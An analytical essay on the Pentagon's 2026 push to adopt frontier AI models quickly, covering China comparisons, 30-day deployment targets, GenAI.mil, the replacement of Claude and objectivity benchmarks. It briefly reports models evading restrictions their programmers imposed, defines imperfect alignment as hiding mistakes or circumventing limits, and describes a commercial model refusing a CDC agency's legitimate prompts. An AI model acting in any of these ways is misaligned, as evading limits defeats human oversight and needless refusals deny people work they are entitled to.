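The significance of these tenders is less certain. According to Taiwan News (2025), Reuters found DeepSeek in about a dozen PLA tenders in 2025, fewer than Jamestown found. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, and the Chinese defence ministry, DeepSeek and the arms maker Norinco did not respond to its questions, according to a version of the report in the Taipei Times (2025). The two counts may cover different sets of documents. Either way, a tender notice shows what an office wants to buy. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) argues that governments' procurement records are better evidence of which models they license than of which offices use them every day. A drone swarm in a tender may be years from working, or may never work. The counts could also be too low, because secret programmes don't appear in public notices.

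Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defence specialists worried that technical problems would keep the PLA from benefiting fully from AI. Military writers in any country have reason to stress shortcomings, because it can help them get funding. Even so, the articles help correct the image of a rival with no problems of testing or trust.

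The evidence supports the claim that China is adopting military AI quickly and broadly. It does not establish that the PLA is ahead, or that its soldiers use language models more than the roughly one million people on GenAI.mil do. CSET's researchers saw China's rapid prototyping as a reason for the United States to reform its defence purchasing and allow quicker experiments. They called for "responsible AI adoption" in the same sentence, so their findings are hard to use as an argument for speed at the expense of safeguards.

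### The gap in computing power

Hegseth counts computing power among America's strengths, and Chinese purchasing partly supports this view. CSET's researchers found evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips, which it would have less reason to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. This suggests that the United States leads in chips, but it doesn't show by how much.

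A gap in computing capacity matters most for training, because a company needs an enormous amount to produce the next frontier model. A military needs much less to run an existing model, at least for a modest number of users. China could therefore lag in building the best models and still put good ones into many headquarters.

Some Chinese buyers still obtain chips that American export controls restrict. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In that period, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, enough to fill seven servers of eight chips each, a common arrangement. Some of these buyers used their academic status to obscure ties to military and intelligence bodies. The true number of chips is probably higher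 because buyers often hide them in large mixed orders, but the documented purchases are far too few to train a frontier model.

These facts support a different policy from the one in Hegseth's memo. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, notes that many of the models the PLA wants, including DeepSeek's, were built using American-designed chips, and argues from this for limiting China's access to advanced computing. Such export controls are meant to preserve a lead by slowing the rival. They don't require the Pentagon to shorten its tests or a provider to drop its usage policy. But they may fail, or push China to develop better chips of its own, so the Pentagon can't rely on them alone.

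Even a large lead in computing wouldn't determine how long a lead in models will last. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, warned in 2026 that China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope". Mythos is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Klare, who quotes the warning, writes that the administration and Anthropic at first tried to restrict access to the model, while experts realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would soon have something similar. If Sulmeyer is right, American forces have little time to use such a capability before China has it, so delays in adopting it matter more.

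### Does delay cost more than faults?

In the memo's most disputed sentence, Hegseth wrote that the dangers of going too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a model pursues what its makers and users intend. A model is imperfectly aligned if, for example, it hides a mistake or gets around a restriction to finish a task. Hegseth does not define the word, and in a memo about management it could also mean agreement between offices. Since he was writing about frontier models, most readers will assume the technical meaning and read the sentence as a claim about safety.

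He offers no figures for either risk. The comparison needs at least four quantities: the benefit the armed forces lose in each month of delay, the number of months that testing takes, the chance that testing would catch a serious fault, and the harm the fault would otherwise do. Testing is worth the delay if

*chance of catching the fault × harm from the fault > monthly loss from delay × months of testing.*

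Whether a department should delay a tool to test it depends heavily on the tool's use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is worth $1 million a month and that three months of testing have a 10% chance of catching a serious fault. The delay costs $3 million. If the fault would cause $10 million of damage, testing saves an expected $1 million, so the department should release the tool now. If the fault would cause $100 million, testing saves an expected $10 million, so the department should wait. An assistant that drafts training schedules is probably like the first case, and software that recommends targets is more like the second, with lives at stake as well as money.

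The monthly loss from delay can also be very large, and it is far larger during a war, or just before one, than in a long peace. Hegseth told the department to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which in effect means assuming a large monthly loss for every project, including those unrelated to fighting.

Past weapons programmes give examples both for and against moving quickly. Defenders of speed have a strong example in the Pentagon's delay in supplying vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Marines in Iraq sent an urgent request for them in February 2005, but the vehicles became a top priority for the department only in 2007. In the meantime, troops rode in more vulnerable vehicles, and some of them died. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that Marine Corps officials had not acted on the request properly.

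In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Defense to field a first defence against long-range missiles by 2004, so it produced and installed interceptors while it was still developing them. GAO reported in 2012 that the programme had discovered a design problem in a newer interceptor that was already in production. Haste had left the country with equipment it might have to refit and could not fully trust. The cost of confirming through flight tests that the interceptor worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

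The armoured vehicles used fairly well-understood technology against a threat that was killing people every week. The interceptors were new, and engineers could learn about their faults only through difficult tests. Frontier models are somewhere between the two. Millions of people use them for office work and know their ordinary mistakes quite well, but very few know how the models behave over weeks of combat planning against an opponent who is trying to deceive them. A single model may also serve many headquarters, so one fault could affect all of them on the same day.

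Competition itself can make people less careful. Annett and Giordano think the pressure to adopt AI "can reduce institutional tolerance for deep evaluation". *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take a larger risk.

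In their model, one team wins everything. This fits the race to build a transformative system better than it fits military purchasing, where a force that adopts a chatbot three months late can catch up. The mechanism still applies to purchasing in a weaker form. If the United States and China each cut testing by three months, neither gains ground on the other and both have less reliable weapons. American promises of a "decisive and enduring" advantage also give Chinese officials a reason to hurry, and PLA tenders give Americans the same reason. However, the two governments agreed on 26 September 2026 to establish a formal dialogue on AI, with a session planned for November, according to ChinaTechNews.

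#### The best reply for speed

The best defence of Hegseth's sentence relies on the word "imperfect". Nobody knows how to align a frontier model perfectly, so a department that waited for perfect alignment would never deploy one. People doing the same work without AI also make mistakes, such as misreading images when tired, and some of those mistakes kill civilians. A fair test would compare the model with current practice, and on some tasks a flawed model may already be safer.

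Defenders can also argue that use reveals faults which laboratory tests miss. Hegseth wanted projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement", with feedback from operators within days. Most software companies work this way, and it is sensible for a tool whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It works less well where the first serious failure could be a strike on the wrong building, or where a fault stays hidden until a war begins.

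Official policy has also changed since January. NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing. Three days before it, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that Klare says provides for companies to submit their most advanced models voluntarily for government review before release. Klare regards the two documents together as a turn towards greater caution, and attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had evaded the restrictions their programmers imposed. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, interprets NSPM-11 in nearly the opposite way, as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Both readings have some support, because Trump demanded faster adoption and rigorous testing in NSPM-11 without saying which takes priority when they conflict.

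#### What evidence would help

The department could settle much of the matter itself. For each use, it could give the same tasks to staff with and without a model, and record serious errors as well as time saved. It could also keep a register of failures in service and note whether a longer test would have caught them. Simulations can help with situations that are too dangerous to try. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, sets out a benchmark for the legal risk and moral harm that arise when language models make military decisions. For the comparison with the PLA, intelligence about how quickly its units actually use their new systems would be more useful than another count of tenders.

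The figures Hegseth ordered on speed, use and mission impact do not include a count of errors or accidents. The mission impact figures might capture some of them, but a department that measures speed in detail and hardly measures failure will tend to conclude that moving fast is working. The claim is reasonable for low-risk office tools but unproven for targeting, cyber operations and other uses where mistakes are hard to reverse.

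### Do providers' limits cause the delay?

The government controls nearly all the obstacles that Hegseth listed, such as security approvals and contracting. NSPM-11 similarly blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", along with dependence on single suppliers. Courtney documented that the Air Force takes three to six months to authorise software, while the memo allows only 30 days after a model's release. Even if a company delivered a model on the day of its release, authorisation could still delay its use.

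Speed was already a priority before 2026. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts Hegseth's document as the third such strategy in four years and notes that the Biden administration's 2023 version also emphasised the rapid adoption of commercial models. The new strategy was more specific about how to do this and did not mention ethical use. If two earlier strategies had not produced the speed officials wanted, the reason is more likely to be the department's procedures than a lack of enthusiasm or the conduct of its suppliers.

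Hegseth objects to usage policies elsewhere in the memo, in a passage about "responsible AI". These policies forbid certain uses but don't usually delay others. Claude, for example, spread widely through the department while Anthropic's restrictions were in force. Klare recounts that in the talks of February 2026, the company refused to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Anyone who thinks the country needs those two uses to keep up with China has a reason to object to the restrictions, but has to argue for the uses themselves, because the general need for speed doesn't justify them.

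Negotiations over limits can take time, and an unclear rule may make an officer hesitate in an emergency. Commanders also have good reason to worry that a supplier could withdraw a model during a war, and in NSPM-11 Trump called for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". This concern is about who controls a system once the armed forces depend on it, and would remain even if the United States had no rival in AI. Competition with China is a good reason for the Pentagon to ask providers for faster delivery, and a better reason to fix its own approvals, but a much weaker reason to demand that providers give up their limits.

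## New models within 30 days, from more than one supplier

Hegseth blamed the Defense Department's own procedures for much of its slowness. In the January 2026 Department of War memo, he ordered the CDAO to agree a schedule with providers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He called this "AI Model Parity", meaning that the armed forces should have models nearly as new as those available to the public, not that they should keep level with China.

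Hegseth also made the deadline "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", so officials choosing between companies should give a lot of weight to how fast each can deliver. The criterion covers only future purchases, and the CDAO signed its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI before the memo existed. Hegseth set no penalty for late delivery, and he didn't define "deployed" or "public release". A model might count as deployed when it reaches one unclassified chat portal, or only when it reaches the secret networks as well, and a public release might or might not include a trial version. Depending on the reading, the same delivery could be on time or months late.

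How much the deadline helps depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a company releases one every 60 days. If each takes 30 days to reach the armed forces, staff have the company's newest model half the time. If each takes 56 days, they have it for only four days in every 60. If each takes 18 months, they are about nine models behind.

The last case has a precedent. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4, an OpenAI model, available in its cloud for Top Secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*. This was close to the hardest kind of deployment, because the network had no connection to the internet. Still, the 18 months give an idea of how large a change Hegseth was asking for.

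### What has to happen in those 30 days

The provider, or the cloud company that hosts its model, first has to install the model on servers with the right approval. For unclassified work, these can be similar to the servers in the company's ordinary cloud. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said in an interview that Google separates government customers by software, while others use physically separate data centres (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). She said Google's approach gets its commercial products approved faster than competitors'. Dahut was selling the service, but her reasoning is sound, because examiners have less to check if the government's version is the same software on the same kind of servers. On a classified network, engineers have to bring the model in from outside, and the network needs enough AI chips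 of its own to run it.

Security staff then test the service, checking who can log in, where the data go, whether the provider can see what users type, and whether someone could trick the model into leaking information. The authorisation to operate comes next, and the 30 days are most likely to run out at this stage, given the delays Courtney found in the Air Force. As a remedy, Hegseth told the CDAO to work with the department's chief information officer on reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's authorisation without repeating the work.

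A new version of an approved product should take much less time to approve than a new supplier's first product, because the servers, log-in system and data protections stay the same and only the model changes. Hegseth did not distinguish between the two in the memo.

Integrating a new model into a chat portal takes little time, since it appears as another choice in a menu. Integration takes longer in software such as the Maven Smart System, where the model has to read particular kinds of report, call other programs and return answers in a format the software can use. Staff also need training. The Department of War offered free GenAI.mil courses to all three million of its employees from the start, but it cannot retrain them every time a model changes, so most will learn about a new version by using it.

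### GenAI.mil's first nine months

The GenAI.mil portal is the best public test of the deadline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | The portal opens with Google's Gemini |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth sets the 30-day deadline |
| 12 January | Hegseth says in a speech that Grok, xAI's model, will join |
| 9 February | OpenAI and the department announce ChatGPT for the portal |
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro becomes generally available to users |
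| 16 June | News reports carry OpenAI's forecast of "early July" for ChatGPT |
| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok both become available |

Pentagon leaders had promised Grok for "early 2026", according to an article on the website of JTNC, a military networking office. Grok arrived 231 days after Hegseth's speech. ChatGPT arrived 203 days after OpenAI announced it in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). That was about eight weeks later than the company's forecast, reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Staff could not use ChatGPT on the portal before then, so any ChatGPT model that the public received between February and the end of July missed the 30-day limit there.

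This was a supplier's first product on the network, which is the slower kind of case. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the wait for ChatGPT to "months of security testing". If that is right, officials let the deadline slip and finished the checks, which should reassure anyone who feared they would cut the checks short to meet it.

Gemini shows how long an update takes once the supplier is in place. Google's commercial customers received Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and GenAI.mil users received it in April. Dahut described those users as "only eight weeks behind", which is nearly twice the 30-day limit. But they had already had a preview version for several weeks. If a preview counts as deployment, Google came close to the deadline and may have met it. Eight weeks is still far shorter than 18 months, although it is much easier to install a model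 on an unclassified portal than in a Top Secret cloud.

The age of the other two models is harder to establish. The Department of War notice for ChatGPT Mil, the military edition, lists chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with more features to follow, but it doesn't name the underlying model. MeriTalk's list of Grok for Government features, which includes fast and expert reasoning modes, doesn't identify a version either. When the two products arrived on 31 August, they could have been running the newest models or models from the spring. The department could remove the doubt by publishing each model's version, its public release date and the date staff received it. Without those dates, outsiders can't check whether suppliers meet a criterion that is supposed to help decide who wins contracts.

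The portal also falls short of Hegseth's memo, which called for it to serve staff "at all classification levels". All the products it offered in August 2026 were approved only for IL5, which excludes classified data. In July, Stanley was still planning to bring it to higher levels, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

### What the user counts measure

Staff took up the portal quickly. Dahut counted 500,000 users in the first week and a million within a month. The total reached almost 1.7 million by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and was only a little above 1.7 million at the end of August, out of more than three million personnel. Growth had nearly stopped before the second and third suppliers arrived, though it had to slow at some point with over half the workforce already counted.

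Michael gave a more dramatic account in June, saying that the number of users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). The 80,000 probably counts people who used AI before the portal opened on 9 December, because otherwise it conflicts with Google's figure of half a million users in the first week. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* made the growth look even larger by calling the 1.5 million "daily users".

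According to a Department of War notice from mid-2026, over 1.6 million personnel "have used" GenAI.mil. That total includes anyone who tried it once in December and never went back, and it can't fall. Use per person also remained light. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that the portal had 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user, only slightly more than when the portal reached a million users, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at the beginning. A smaller group could still be using it all day, and the department would learn more from the size of that group than from the total.

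The growth was only partly "organic", as Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called it because the department offers the tools without prescribing how people use them. A poster in the Pentagon in December said employees were "highly encouraged" to use the new tool, and within two months five of the six military branches had made it their chosen platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The department has also moved GAMECHANGER, an older search tool, onto the portal, so people who only wanted the search tool may now be counted as generative AI users.

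User counts don't measure time saved, but Kliger's team gave some examples of it. One user at the Navy's recruiting command built a personnel database in three months that would otherwise have taken several years, and a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of work specifications from weeks to hours. These examples are encouraging, but the team chose them, and such a selection is unlikely to include cases where staff lost time to a chatbot's errors, such as an invented regulation.

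Some users also find the official tools much less capable than those they can buy themselves. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an anonymous official who pays for Claude at home and uses it to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official complained of having no API access (a way for other software to send requests to the model directly), no way to build agents and no link between GenAI.mil and an email inbox. Another official was more positive and had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, an instruction that will raise the number of users whether or not the work improves.

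The complaint about agents is puzzling, because by April users had built more than 100,000 of them with a Google tool on the portal, and in July a CDAO task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build more. The official may have meant agents that can act in other systems, such as a calendar or a personnel database. An agent that only summarises uploaded documents is much less useful than one that can also fetch the documents and send the result. If that is what the official meant, having the newest model matters less than Hegseth supposed, because an eight-week-old model connected to a person's files and email could easily save more time than a brand-new one in a separate window.

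### The case for several suppliers

Michael has argued that the Pentagon's being "solely reliant on one model" would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because the lead in AI changes hands every month, "maybe every week". He also thought that models have different strengths. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

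"Solely" is a little strong, since OpenAI's models were already available in Microsoft's most highly classified cloud. But Claude was the dominant model built into the software that commanders use. GenAI.mil had the same weakness, because Google was its only supplier for 265 days. A serious fault in Gemini during that time would have left more than a million users without a replacement on the portal.

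Having several suppliers also protects the department if one goes bankrupt, suffers an attack or refuses a contract term, and it helps the department negotiate on price. But it also means more models to check. If three suppliers each release a model every 60 days, officials have to check about 18 new versions a year. If they take the full 30 days for each, they will usually be examining one or two at once, and sometimes three. The same security staff have to meet Hegseth's demands for both speed and choice.

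By May 2026 eight companies had agreed to provide technology for classified networks. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) names them and gives the levels as IL6 and IL7, a label for something above the Pentagon's usual scale. They don't all supply the same thing:

| Companies | What they mainly contribute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Their own closed models: ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (SpaceX now owns xAI) |
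| Nvidia, Reflection | Open-weight models, which the department can run and adapt for itself |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Clouds in which other companies' models can run |

The department has about five sources of models, perhaps three of them at the frontier. If two models run in the same cloud company's data centres, a failure there can stop both, so the department has less protection than the number of suppliers suggests.

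### Making the model a replaceable part

A contract with a second supplier is of little use if the software works only with the first supplier's model. Hegseth therefore told the managers of individual AI programmes to enforce "Modular Open System Architectures". In a modular system, each part connects to the others through a documented interface, so any part that fits the interface can be used. The aim was "component replacement at commercial velocity".

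He added the more demanding condition that programme managers must obtain enough documentation for another company to connect its product "without prime contractor support". The prime contractor is the company with the main contract, such as Palantir for Maven. A prime contractor that withholds details of its interfaces can charge for every change or make a competitor's product very difficult to add. Forecast International notes that the modular approach is an old Pentagon policy, but contractors are likely to be more interested in the requirement to manage without the prime contractor.

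Two language models with a common interface are still not interchangeable. Engineers write instructions to suit one model, and a different model may follow them too literally or ignore some of them. It may also format a table in a way the next program can't read. The old model's test results don't measure the new one's errors, and experienced users have to relearn when to distrust an answer. Even a well-designed system needs a period in which the old and new models do the same tasks side by side.

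Making models replaceable can also shift dependence to the platform that runs them. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said in an interview that the people who build AI applications on its software choose which models to use, and that being able to switch has driven the company's commercial growth (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). This is convenient for the Pentagon, but it also means that model suppliers compete with each other while Palantir stays. The department's spokespersons have talked of "eliminating vendor lock" when adding a model to GenAI.mil, but a command that has built its plans, data connections and training around one company's platform would find the platform much harder to replace than the model. Hegseth's condition on documentation is meant to address this problem, but it will only work if programme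 managers insist on it when they sign contracts.

### Replacing Claude

The department has tested replacing a provider on a large scale once. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to accept unrestricted lawful use, and allowed six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). That put the deadline at the end of August.

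Deploying a replacement took much longer than signing one. OpenAI announced an agreement for the classified networks within hours, Scientific American reported. More than three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% could have been a few forgotten programs or the ones hardest to change.

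On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, a story Prensa Libre carried in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Former military staff and contractors told the BBC that people were still actively using Claude to analyse data the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). The South Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, but the end of August to 5 October is only five weeks.

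The whole replacement took 220 days, which is quite fast for an organisation where approving one piece of software can take half a year. This supports Michael's view that the department can change models. Sankar went further on 11 October, saying the replacement had no operational impact. He said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, so it seems to have avoided swapping one dependence for another. But neither man is a neutral judge of whether the change went well, because Palantir did much of the work and sells the platform, and Michael had argued for the change.

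A proper comparison would test the old and new models on the same intelligence reports and count the errors. Michael said users preferred ChatGPT, but he was comparing "newer versions" of it with whichever Claude they had been using, so part of the preference may come from the age of the models. Grok's speed is easy to notice but gives a commander little evidence of its accuracy.

The conditions were also favourable. Claude kept working during the handover, so staff could move one task at a time, and several rivals wanted the business. If a provider's model stopped overnight, because of a cyberattack or a decision by the company, the department would have no time for a gradual handover. It would need a second model already approved, connected and familiar to the staff. The move off Claude shows that a frontier model can be replaced in about seven months, but it isn't good evidence that the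 department could do it in a week.

### Testing under a 30-day limit

Thirty days is enough time to repeat a prepared set of tests but little time to find out how an unfamiliar model behaves in a long planning exercise, especially when security checks, integration and training have to fit into the same month.

Frequent updates make the difficulty worse, because a new version can be better on average but worse at one task that a particular office depends on. Suppose an intelligence unit has spent a month learning that its model confuses two types of radar and has added a check for this. The next version may tell the radars apart but confuse two types of ship, which the existing check would not catch.

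The department can reduce the conflict without giving up speed. It can open a new version to volunteers first, as it did with the Gemini preview, and keep the old version running for sensitive work until the tests are done. The memo leaves room for this, because Hegseth asked for a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days. Read literally, the department must be able to install the latest model quickly, but a commander could still decide to wait. However, Hegseth also wrote in the same passage that "we must have the latest and greatest AI models deployed", and an office that always waited would hardly be following the spirit of that.

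Earlier access would help most. The 30 days start at public release, but a provider finishes its model earlier. If it gave the department a copy three weeks before release, testers would have 51 days instead of 30 and the department would still meet the deadline. The voluntary government reviews under President Trump's June 2026 order could serve this purpose if the reviewers share their results with the people who approve military systems. But testing a model for general dangers won't show whether it can read a particular unit's maintenance records, so some of the work has to wait until the model is on the military network.

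### Which providers gain from the deadline

A company with its own approved cloud has an advantage because it can install a new model without waiting for a partner. Google was first on GenAI.mil and was updating Gemini there while OpenAI and xAI were still waiting to join. Large companies can also pay for staff dedicated to security paperwork. A small developer with an excellent model would probably have to reach the department through another company's approved cloud, on that company's timetable.

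The deadline also favours standard commercial products over special military ones, because providers must rebuild and retest every change made for the armed forces when the next version comes out. Providers therefore have a reason to keep the government's edition as close as possible to the public one. This saves money but may leave the armed forces with a model that handles office prose well but military terms poorly. Open-weight models benefit too, because the department can begin installing one the day its developer publishes the weights, although it then has to do the hosting and support that a provider would otherwise sell it.

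Getting new models quickly can conflict with keeping suppliers replaceable. Kliger said that Google's engineers were working with the department's to bring in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and cited China's tight links between state and industry as a reason for close cooperation with American labs. Such cooperation is probably the fastest way to install a model, but it also gives Google knowledge of the department's systems that competitors lack, which may make Google harder to replace.

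A more basic flaw is that the criterion rewards newness, which is only a rough guide to quality. Suppose one company delivers every model after 20 days and a second takes 45. If the second company's 45-day-old model is better at the work than the first company's latest, the department should prefer it, but the first company still does better on the criterion. Officials could avoid this by taking the models each company can have running on the military network on a given date and comparing them on the department's own tasks. Late delivery would still hurt a provider, since it would have to compete with an older model, but only to the extent that the delay left users with a worse one.

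## How the model must behave and who controls it

A model can reach the military network on time, under a contract that permits every lawful use, and still give a slanted answer or decline to answer. The contract covers what the department may ask for, but the model's answers depend on how the provider trained it and on who can change or switch off the copy the armed forces use. Hegseth and President Trump have set requirements on both, and a 2026 lawsuit revealed some of the technical facts.

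### The objectivity benchmarks

In the January 2026 Department of War memo, Hegseth gave the CDAO until 9 April to establish objectivity benchmarks as "a primary procurement criterion". He also made the 30-day deadline for new models a primary criterion. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Hegseth did not say what the questions should cover, who should score the answers or what score a model needs.

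The CDAO had published no objectivity benchmark by early December 2026. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee five weeks after the deadline, describes the office's work but does not mention the benchmarks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October, repeats the criterion in its summary of the memo without naming a test. The office may have written a benchmark and kept it internal. It would have good reason to keep the questions secret, since a provider could train its model to answer them. But it could still publish the topics, scoring method and pass mark, without which a company can do little to meet the criterion.

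What the department has issued is a set of templates for asking companies about their models. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent out standard wording for solicitations and contracts, along with a form for deciding how much information to request, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The templates apply an order that Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles:

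- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) applied these principles by telling agencies to request at least the provider's usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, any training done abroad, and the results of the company's own bias tests. He also told agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition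 of payment, so that they can end a contract if a company refuses to correct a violation. The memo sets no minimum score, and Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that it does not prohibit the purchase of any particular model.

Vought's rules also exempt national security systems, which include intelligence and command systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The rules therefore bind the Pentagon more clearly when it buys office software than when it buys software for commanding forces. Hegseth's benchmarks had no such exemption, so they would have covered the more dangerous uses.

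### Why political neutrality is hard to test

One common method, which Vought mentions, uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one speech supporting higher taxes and another supporting lower taxes, then compare their length, quality and warnings. If the model writes the first speech well and lectures the user about the second, that is good evidence of bias.

The method works less well on questions of fact. If one politician has a criminal conviction and a rival does not, two equally flattering biographies would be neutral but misleading. Testers can check a date or a vote against records, but scoring neutrality requires someone to decide what a fair answer is, and people with different politics will often disagree.

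Political quizzes avoid some of this work by asking the model to agree or disagree with set statements. Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026), an opinion piece, calls such quizzes an imperfect measure and the whole process of measuring political bias "fraught". A model's quiz answers may also be a poor guide to how it would summarise a bill for an officer.

A model can score well on neutrality by declining to discuss politics. The version of the piece in Defense One (2026) says Claude is among the most successful models at avoiding political positions, an approach that Stanford researchers describe as approximating neutrality by refusal. Grok's answers had shifted towards the views of its founder, Elon Musk, and the piece says the Pentagon had made no effort to push Grok towards neutrality as a condition of purchase. The piece is plainly hostile to the policy, but the department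 could answer it most simply by publishing a benchmark, because all the suppliers would face the same questions.

Trump's order makes the problem harder by forbidding judgments that developers encode *intentionally*. A benchmark can show that a model's answers lean one way, but not whether the developer intended the lean or it came from the training text. Documents about training may help establish intent. In August 2026, EPIC (2026) and three other groups urged the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, to drop the principles from its contracts, arguing that they are ill-defined.

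Political neutrality is also a small part of what the armed forces need from a model. Vought himself suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cyberattacks. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Testers can partly answer this for intentions by collecting the model's forecasts and checking how often they come true. If it gives 100 events a 70% chance and about 70 happen, its confidence is about right. Targeting priorities depend on what a commander values, so there may be no objective answer to score.

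Answers to other military questions are much easier to check. Stanley told Congress that agents on GenAI.mil give staff "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Military lawyers could write several hundred questions on that subject, mark the agents' answers and publish the error rate, which would be more informative to a commander than the results of a political quiz.

### Refusals and government versions

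Providers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate filters that block requests or answers. An "any lawful use" clause permits the customer to ask, but it does not remove the training or the filters, so the model may still refuse. GSA drafted a stronger clause requiring AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", but later removed it, and EPIC welcomed the removal.

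Providers have good reason to make public models cautious, because they know little about who is asking. The same caution is much harder to justify in a government laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask how a pathogen spreads intends harm, compared with one in a million government scientists. Refusing to answer would then turn away 999 honest people for each dangerous one among the public, and 999,999 among the scientists.

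In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the wrong version of Claude for its work. It was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC, and an email from Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon described the problem as "almost resolved". The fullest public account of the incident is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly, but the judge found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

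The incident is fair evidence that a commercial model can get in the way of legitimate government work. It is poor evidence about Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, because the CDC wasn't using it. The Defense Department had used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. According to the order, the two versions differ as follows:

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
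|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors the model to national security users |
| Live safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allows offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, among other things |

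Other companies' models also have military versions, as Anthropic's do. By September 2026 the department had begun deploying what Vincent called "military-tuned frontier AI models" more widely, while moving its classified work off Claude.

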